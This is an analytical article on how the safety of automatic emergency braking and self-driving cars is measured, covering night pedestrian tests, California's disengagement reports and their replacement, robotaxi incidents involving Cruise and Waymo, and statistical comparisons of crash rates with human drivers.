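The system worked as well under street lamps as in daylight, so the problem is a lack of light rather than night itself. Only some of the crashes in the sample happened on unlit roads, so a small benefit there could have gone undetected, but one as large as the benefit in daylight would have been harder to miss. Unlit roads matter because 34% of American pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened on them at night, according to Streetsblog USA.

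### What changed when IIHS tested at night

IIHS introduced a night test of automatic braking for pedestrians in August 2022. Cars.com describes two scenarios, an adult crossing the road and an adult walking along its edge, at speeds from 12 to 37 mph. Each car made five runs on dry pavement, with high and low headlight beams. FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half got the lowest rating or no credit. According to IIHS, eight of the 12 vehicles in that low-scoring group had earned one of the two best ratings in daylight.

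Some models from Ford, Nissan and Toyota did well from the start, so the technology of the time was capable of the task. IIHS had already petitioned the government that March to require automatic brakes that work in the dark.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024. It requires new cars to avoid other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. The title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is premature because the public still has 60 days to comment and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes a final decision.

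NHTSA wants to delay automatic emergency braking in new cars because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

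The agency's request for data on false alarms is a better argument for caution. A manufacturer can make automatic brakes respond to more pedestrians in the dark by making them react to weaker evidence, but the car will then also brake for shadows, and the driver behind may not stop in time. A test that always puts a real obstacle in the road can't detect false alarms, so a car that braked at everything would get full marks.

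### General improvement or a better test score

Manufacturers respond to ratings. When IIHS replaced its old car-to-car test with a faster one that also used a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, only three of the first ten small SUVs passed. In a later round, 22 of 30 vehicles passed, though not all of these were small SUVs. IIHS has since put more weight on pedestrian detection, and its top award for 2026 requires a good rating in that test.

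When a test is published, engineers can improve a car's brakes in general or only for the test's dummy at a few speeds. AAA's results suggest that much of the progress is general, at least for stopping behind another vehicle. In AAA's test, which is separate from the published one, the 2024 cars avoided every collision at up to 35 mph, while the older cars avoided only about half.

Evidence about pedestrians at night is less encouraging. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, varying its clothing and the street lighting. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing that makes people more visible to drivers may make them harder for automatic braking systems to detect. Road workers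 wear such clothing because they are at risk of being hit. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the result "untenable" and said that some manufacturers needed to adjust their systems.

Three models are too few to judge an industry, and manufacturers had probably finished most of the design work on 2023 cars before they saw the first night ratings. NHTSA's results for 2025 cars are more relevant and suggest that darkness remains a problem. The best check would be to repeat the crash study with cars designed since 2022. If manufacturers have improved automatic braking in general, those cars should have fewer pedestrian crashes on unlit roads, whatever the pedestrians are wearing.

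### Why weather differs from an opponent

A guided shell's success rate did not hold from year to year under Russian jamming, but a rate measured on unlit roads this year should hold next year for the same car, because darkness does not adapt to the car. It is therefore reasonable to reweight the results for a particular place.

Suppose that the brakes prevent 32% of pedestrian deaths in daylight and on lit roads, and none on unlit roads at night. The overall benefit then depends on where people die:

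| Share of pedestrian deaths on unlit roads at night | Deaths prevented if every car has the brakes |
|---|---|
| 10% (an invented, well-lit city) | 29% |
| 34% (the United States, 2015–2019) | 21% |
| 60% (an invented rural county) | 13% |

These figures assume that the brakes prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent crashes, which is probably too generous because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds. A local official can still learn from the calculation that putting up street lamps could make the cars' brakes work better as well as helping drivers to see. A road authority can therefore shift the weights away from the conditions in which a system fails, whereas an enemy shifts them towards those conditions.

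Automatic braking in rain on an unlit road at night still needs its own measurement, because it may perform much worse than the separate results for rain and darkness suggest. Drivers also change their behaviour. They may slow down in heavy rain, or pay less attention because they trust the brakes.

An enemy who knows that the Predator stays on the ground in rain can move on rainy days. A commander who averages the drone's success rates in different kinds of weather, weighted by the local forecast, would then overestimate how much of the enemy's movement the drone will see, even if every measured rate is correct.

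## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

When a self-driving car is tested, a person called a safety driver takes over when needed. A disengagement occurs when the car or the safety driver switches off the self-driving mode during a test. From 2014 to 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report their disengagements on public roads. Claims Journal (2020) called the results the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. People used miles per disengagement to judge which cars were nearly ready to drive alone.

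The disengagement reports were a poor guide to reliability because they described developmental tests. Companies were driving unfinished cars to find faults, and each company chose its own roads, hours and safety drivers. A DMV spokesman told Claims Journal that nobody should use the reports to compare companies or to draw broad conclusions about the technology.

### What companies had to report

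Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the car detected a failure in its own technology, or if safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required switching the system off. Takeovers that safety did not require did not count, so the company had to decide which ones had been necessary.

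Each annual report covered 1 December to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company stated who or what initiated it, the type of road, and the circumstances in plain language. The company also reported each car's monthly mileage in self-driving mode, but not by type of road, so readers could count the disengagements on city streets but could not calculate the rate per mile there.

The reports also left out a lot of testing. The California DMV's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions: simulation, private roads, other states, and driver-assistance systems that a person must constantly supervise. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) reports that Honda and Volkswagen held permits in 2016 but drove no self-driving miles on California's public roads, preferring private courses or other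 states. Aurora drove only 13,429 fully autonomous miles on public roads in 2019 but ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Tesla classed the system it sells as "Full Self Driving" as driver assistance, so its customers' drives did not count.

The most important exclusion was driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer its cars or rides commercially. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), by San Francisco County's transport planners, shows reported test miles falling from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had moved more of its driving from testing to deployment. Self-driving taxi trips in San Francisco had grown from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, so the reports covered less of the driving while the public's exposure to it was growing.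 A California bill, AB 3061, would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the exemption was still in place in February 2026.

### The figures for selected years

The figures below for 2015 and 2016 come from Harris, and those for 2019 come from Claims Journal. The figures for 2021 come from *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 2022 article on 4brad by the technology writer Brad Templeton.

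| Year | Company | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Waymo (then part of Google) | About 1,250 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | Waymo | 5,128 | 0.2 |
| 2016 | Tesla | 3 | 331 |
| 2016 | Bosch | 0.7 | 1,467 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 13,219 | 0.076 |
| 2019 | Cruise (General Motors) | 12,221 | 0.082 |
| 2019 | Zoox | About 1,700 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | Apple | About 118 | 8.5 |
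| 2021 | Cruise | About 40,000 | 0.025 |
| 2021 | AutoX | About 50,000 | 0.02 |

In 2016 nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements. More than half came from Bosch, whose three cars drove only 983 miles. Waymo drove over 95% of all the miles and had about 5% of the disengagements, so the total isn't representative of either company. Harris attributes the difference to how the companies counted disengagements and what they used their permits for, and points out that Waymo's cars were not thousands of times safer than Bosch's. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor Harris interviewed, thought that companies with few miles and many disengagements were probably taking a car out occasionally to collect data for a particular project. Nearly all of Tesla's 182 disengagements happened in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

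Waymo and Cruise had almost equal disengagement rates in 2019, and the 8% difference between them could easily be chance because the counts were so small. All 62 companies that had to report drove nearly 2.9 million miles that year. Even if Waymo and Cruise had driven all those miles, they would have had fewer than 240 disengagements between them.

Tesla reported one 12-mile drive in 2019, with no disengagements, which gives it an infinite number of miles per disengagement. By the rule of three, 12 miles without a disengagement show only that the true rate was probably below one disengagement every four miles.

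The last report, published in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles. In its announcement, the DMV gave no rates for individual companies and again warned against comparing them.

### How the rate can change when the cars do not

Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles, half in a city and half on freeways. Its safety drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. The company reports every takeover, which makes 50 disengagements in the city and five on freeways. Its well-tested cars drive 60,000 of the miles and have 11 disengagements, while its new prototypes drive 40,000 and have 44.

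Each row below makes one change to this invented company and leaves the cars and their software as they were.

| Change | Miles reported | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 55 | 1,818 |
| Only 20% of the miles are in the city | 100,000 | 28 | 3,571 |
| Safety drivers take over 40% less often | 100,000 | 33 | 3,030 |
| The company judges only one takeover in five necessary | 100,000 | 11 | 9,091 |
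| The well-tested cars move to a deployment permit | 40,000 | 44 | 909 |

Easier roads, more tolerant safety drivers and a narrower reading of "necessary" would together raise the figure about 16-fold, to nearly 30,000 miles, if their effects multiplied. The combined effect would probably be smaller, because the situations a tolerant safety driver ignores are mostly ones the company would later have judged harmless anyway. The change in the last row lowers the figure, because a company that puts its best cars into commercial service leaves its worst ones in the reports and so appears to have got worse.

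Similarly, Waymo's miles per disengagement dropped sharply in 2021. The company attributed the drop to a new vehicle, a Jaguar, but it had also moved much of its testing from Silicon Valley to the harder streets of San Francisco. Templeton notes that the two effects can't be separated. If the reports had given miles for each city, a reader could have used the reweighting method described at the start to compare the old and new cars on similar roads.

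Some improvements are too large for changes in counting to explain. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under three in September 2016. The June 2015 rate is based on only two or three takeovers in less than five miles. But in September 2016 Cruise's cars drove more than 2,000 miles with only about half a dozen takeovers, so they had almost certainly become better at driving.

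### Simulating what would have happened

Waymo's safety drivers took over many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only 124 disengagements for 2016. According to Harris, Waymo reported a driver's takeover only if the car did something unsafe in a counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the driver had not acted. Engineers use the car's recordings from before the takeover to rebuild the scene in a simulator, then let the software carry on driving.

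This was a reasonable reading of a rule that counted only takeovers that safety required. Waymo also provided a more useful number, its estimate of how many disengagements would have ended in a collision without the takeover. It counted 13 in 2015, or about one every 33,000 miles, and nine in 2016, or one every 71,000 miles. The predicted collision rate thus fell by just over half, while the disengagement rate fell by three-quarters. The counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the fall in predicted collisions, but the comparison suggests that the fall in disengagements overstated the fall in crash risk.

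The simulation is hardest to trust when other people are involved. Once the simulated car departs from what the real car did, the recording no longer shows how a cyclist or another driver would have responded. If the simulated cyclist always brakes in time, the software will look safer than it is. If the cyclist only repeats the recorded movements, the simulator may predict a collision that a real person would have avoided. The company also builds the simulator itself and has an interest in a good result.

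Even a low error rate matters because a company discards so many takeovers. Suppose safety drivers took over 5,000 times, the company reported 124 of these, and the simulation wrongly showed 1% of the rest to be safe. The company would have left out 49 unsafe events, and the correct total would be 173, about 40% more than it reported. Nobody outside the company could discover this from the annual report, which omitted the takeovers the company had judged unnecessary.

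### Why cautious testing looked worse

The reports also made cars look less reliable than they were. Companies tell safety drivers to take over if they have any concern, and often there was no real danger. A company that reported all these takeovers would have a worse rate than one that ran simulations to check them and left most of them out. Templeton guessed that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only the takeovers that had prevented real danger, while the others might not be.

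Software can be overcautious too. Self-driving software checks itself for faults, and each company decides which warnings are serious enough for the software to hand control back to the safety driver. Such a disengagement counted even if testing later showed it was unnecessary, so stricter self-checks could lower a company's score. Walker Smith asked whether Waymo's cars could have pulled over safely by themselves when the software handed back control. If so, a disengagement with a safety driver on board might have been only a short delay for passengers in a driverless car.

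The worst effect of ranking companies by disengagements would have been to discourage safety drivers from taking over. Chris Urmson, then Aurora's chief executive, told Claims Journal that it creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure and may hesitate. Hesitating improves the company's score but makes a crash more likely. Templeton made the same point and suggested sorting disengagements by what simulation shows: contact with another road user, a broken traffic rule, excessive caution, or a false alarm by the safety driver. That would avoid penalising companies for caution, but he acknowledged that it would be hard to make every company measure the same way without audits.

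Companies had an interest in attacking a measure that could embarrass them. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of their objections were valid. He thought others were "disingenuous" because the same companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement. The rule had always required an explanation detailed enough for a non-technical person to understand.

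### What the causes revealed, and whether the rate predicted crashes

The explanations were often more informative than the totals. Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to software problems. Delphi, a car-parts maker, reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, lists Delphi's reasons, which included construction zones, changing lanes in heavy traffic, emergency vehicles, poor lane markings, cyclists, and failing to detect a traffic light. An engineer can work through such a list fault by fault, and a city can learn which streets are likely to cause trouble. Consumer Watchdog argued that the public had no other way to find out what happened when companies tested cars on its roads.

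It is much less clear that a low disengagement rate meant fewer crashes. None of the disengagements in 2016 resulted in an accident, which is good evidence that the safety drivers were doing their job, but not that the cars could have driven safely without them. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, the disengagement count rises and the crash count does not. Waymo's 23 minor collisions in San Francisco in 2021, over 2.7 million miles by Templeton's count, likewise reflect the combined performance of the car and its safety driver.

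A proper check of whether disengagement rates predict safety would compare each company's rate in testing with its crash rate without a safety driver. By June 2025 only three companies had deployment permits in California, too few to establish a correlation. In one prominent case, Cruise had one of the best disengagement rates in both 2019 and 2021 but lost its driverless permits in 2023 after a crash that seriously injured a pedestrian.

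Templeton's reading of Cruise's figures for 2021 shows how little an outsider could learn from the rate. Cruise was about to open a driverless taxi service to the public, and he thought it unlikely to do so if its cars were having a true safety incident every 40,000 miles. He therefore assumed that such incidents were rarer than that. This may have been sensible, but the public needed the figures to judge whether Cruise was ready to launch, and his reading relied on Cruise's own judgment that it was.

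### How the reports ended

In April 2025 the California DMV still planned to keep the reports and make them stricter. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports that would include every takeover the safety driver thought appropriate, whatever a later simulation predicted. It excluded only expected disengagements, either in a planned test or at the edge of the area where the car could drive itself. The change would have stopped companies from discarding thousands of takeovers, but it would also have added many more precautionary ones to the figures.

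The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, had already objected to an earlier draft, telling the DMV that supplying so much data, particularly on past disengagements, would be burdensome. In a June 2025 letter, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2025) instead asked the DMV to keep publishing disengagements and to add the location of every reported event. In December the DMV issued a revised draft without the disengagement reports (Transport Topics, *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). The final rules followed on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

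The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine reasons and have little to do with safety. It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Since the DMV's own description didn't match the regulation, it is not surprising that companies counted disengagements differently. But that is also an argument for a clearer definition, which the DMV had drafted only a year before.

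The DMV was right that the disengagement rate could not rank companies or prove a car safe, but it could still have helped regulators decide how much risk to allow during testing. SFCTA separates these two purposes. Its proposed permit system uses disengagements, collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews to decide when a company may expand. A sudden rise in disengagements is a good reason to pause an expansion and investigate, even if nobody knows how many crashes they prevented.

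### What replaced them

The California DMV set out the new measures for cars under test in its adopted text and said in its February press release which ones also apply to deployed cars.

| Measure | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Testing with a safety driver; deployment |
| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car stops and cannot continue; reports include how long it stood there and how it was moved | Driverless testing; deployment |
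| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more | All testing |
| Miles | Distance driven in self-driving mode | All testing; deployment |
| Crashes | The reports that companies must already send to the federal regulator | All testing; deployment |

Police officers can also issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. This gives the DMV evidence that does not originate from the company's judgement.

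Companies testing cars now report most of these measures monthly instead of once a year. They also have to report miles, system failures and immobilised vehicles after deployment, which narrows the largest gap in the old system. But the new reporting duties began only 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest. The last disengagement report covered testing up to the end of November 2025, so almost nine months of testing seem to have gone unreported, apart from any crashes.

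Companies still have some discretion over what to count. They must report a system failure whatever a simulation predicts, but they first decide whether one occurred. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of the deployment rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Suppose every part of a car is working, but the car misjudges a cyclist's path for a second and the safety driver grabs the wheel. The old rule counted that takeover if safety required it. Under the new definition, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The reporting form lists weather and other road users' actions among the possible causes, which suggests the DMV wants a broader reading, but the definition does not make this clear.

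Hard braking is easier to measure objectively, and some research supports its use. In 2025 the California DMV cited a study of human drivers in which a threshold of 0.47 g, about 4.6 m/s², best identified problem drivers. The result may not carry over to self-driving cars, because a human who brakes hard has often noticed something late, while a car with fast sensors may brake hard because a child has just stepped into the road. In a second letter, SFMTA (2025) supported the measure but noted that a braking event can reflect either excellent or unduly risky driving. It also objected to the 35 mph minimum for reporting. San Francisco, where most of California's self-driving has taken place, has virtually no roads that fast, so a company could test there all year and have almost no hard braking to report.

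SFMTA found a similar problem in how the draft it reviewed treated immobilised vehicles. The draft applied to cars stopped in an "active travel lane", which left the company to decide whether a lane was active. It could also be read as excluding a car waiting for advice from a remote assistant, however long it waited. Fire and police crews in San Francisco had sometimes waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to come and deal with a stopped car.

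The new reports also repeat the mismatch between events and miles. Companies must give the coordinates of each system failure to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres, but they report miles only for the whole state. The DMV turned down San Francisco's request for miles by county and large city. If a company had ten system failures over 100,000 miles in San Francisco and ten over 900,000 miles elsewhere, its rates would be one every 10,000 miles in the city and one every 90,000 outside it. The published data would show where all 20 failures happened, but readers could calculate only a statewide rate of one every 50,000 miles, which is a fifth of the city's actual rate.

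## Robotaxis after the safety driver left

Engineers who simulate what a car would have done without its safety driver may not think to include what it does after running someone over, or what happens when hundreds of cars send requests for help at the same time. Both have since happened on public roads with robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis with nobody at the wheel.

### Cruise's crash of 2 October 2023

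Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their two reports into one timeline.

An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had stopped side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

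| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicted that she would cross the car's lane, and the car kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian met, but the software did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
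| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software recorded a side impact |
| +1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath |
| +1.83 | The car began to pull over |
| +8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Pulling over makes sense after a light knock from the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, pulling over made the woman's injuries much worse. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. It stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

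Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car behaved as designed, but its designers had not provided for a person under it. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without looking.

This was a rare scene, and some Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. Koopman disagrees with that defence. The car had detected her getting stuck in traffic one lane away, and some human drivers would have slowed down then.

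Supervised test miles were unlikely to expose the worst part of the design. A safety driver who feels an impact takes control, so the automatic pullover never runs with somebody under the car. Cruise could have found the fault on a closed track, but only if someone had thought to put a dummy under the car. Safety drivers don't always prevent the first collision either. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board.

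*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out a simpler precaution, which was for the car to wait until remote staff confirmed that it was safe to move. Koopman suggests that Cruise may not have required this because the company had faced heavy criticism over stalled cars that blocked traffic. Designing cars to clear the road quickly makes them less likely to block traffic but more likely to move when it isn't safe.

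California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the order stated that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure partly to a poor internet connection while Cruise was showing the video, but Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars.

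Cruise was the client for both investigations. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel also works for Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. That makes their admissions about the car's shortcomings more believable.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

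Waymo's cars wait for remote staff in some situations, and on 20 December 2025 many of them waited too long. A power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers had put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the requests came in a burst and staff fell behind.

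Suppose, for example, that 20 remote staff each need a minute to answer a question. On a normal day, 1,000 cars that each ask once every two hours would send them about eight questions a minute, and they can handle 20. If 300 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes for an answer. A test fleet of ten cars with the same staff would never have to queue, even if a power cut made all ten ask at once.

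The failure therefore involved many cars getting into trouble at once while depending on remote staff. Safety drivers would have hidden it, because they could have driven the cars through the junction. A score for each junction would also have hidden it, since 7,000 successful crossings look excellent. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

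The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and hiring more remote staff would not help cars that had lost their connection. The article warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the road.

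### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update with a formal notice to the regulator, so the cars need not leave the road for long.

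Stopped school buses are a common sight, and nothing overloaded the remote staff. The problem was large because the cars share software, so when one car misjudges a bus, every car in the fleet is likely to make the same mistake. A safety driver who sees the red lights will brake, and the company then has to decide whether the takeover mattered. A simulation designed mainly to detect collisions will find none unless a child is crossing. Testers could find this fault by routing cars past school buses during school hours and checking whether the cars obey the law.

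Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar pattern in 2026. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several entered closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

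*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car hit anything. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, and the halt in California was its second that year.

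At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Road works are common, but crews lay them out differently each time, so a fix that handles last month's closures may not handle the next one. Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads before it expands, but a safety driver who sees cones across the lane will usually steer away before anyone can tell whether the car would have done the same.

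### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

The best evidence in Waymo's favour comes from its cars in actual use. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

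| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. They account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. The difference between three serious crashes and 58 is far too large to be due to chance.

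Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a car no better than a human driver would have had a 15% chance of having none. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove there.

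Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and, using the reweighting described at the start, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that people don't report 32% of them to the police. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

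An independent study by IIHS, the insurers' institute that rates automatic brakes, found a smaller but still large benefit. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This matters because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often report nothing. Waymo had 1.28 such police-reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (68 to 89%).

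The two sources differ most in how often they estimate human drivers have injury crashes. Waymo estimates 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes raises its figure by almost half. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's focus on busy districts, where people crash more often, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. They also left out many minor injuries on Waymo's side, so despite the lower human crash rate they still find a 76% reduction in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%.

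Teoh and colleagues raise several other reservations:

- **Judgement.** Deciding which crashes people would have reported is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three had to settle the case together.
- **Small numbers.** In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this rests on two crashes.
- **Empty cars.** Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they counted, 31 had nobody inside to get hurt.
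- **The human average.** It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not by itself make a robotaxi safe.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo has a good answer to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the drop in injury crashes. It says that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much.

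Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they don't cover the roads from which California removed Waymo. The ban is compatible with the company's safety record, although Sataua (2026) contrasts the two in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, or blocks a junction for an hour, doesn't add to the crash rate. Crash figures measure one important part of reliability. They also measure the cars together with their remote staff, which is fair as long as those staff are available.

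### What is known about Tesla

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It started removing them from some cars in early 2026. The crash record with an employee on board depends on both the car and the employee, as it does with a safety driver.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo would require Tesla's mileage by city, separated into rides with and without an employee. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Companies also remove details from many crash descriptions, and sometimes remove the entire description. The public therefore can't reliably calculate whether Tesla's cars are better or worse than human drivers.

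### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because human drivers cause so few per mile. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

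Waymo now covers that distance much faster. It said in a June 2026 safety update that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles takes about 16 months. Guandian New Media's *Alphabet: Waymo's autonomous miles exceed 300 million* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, announced in late October that the total had passed 300 million.

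That total does not settle the question, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver did nothing to cause. Each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths, or fatal crashes, so far | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed at 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
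|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

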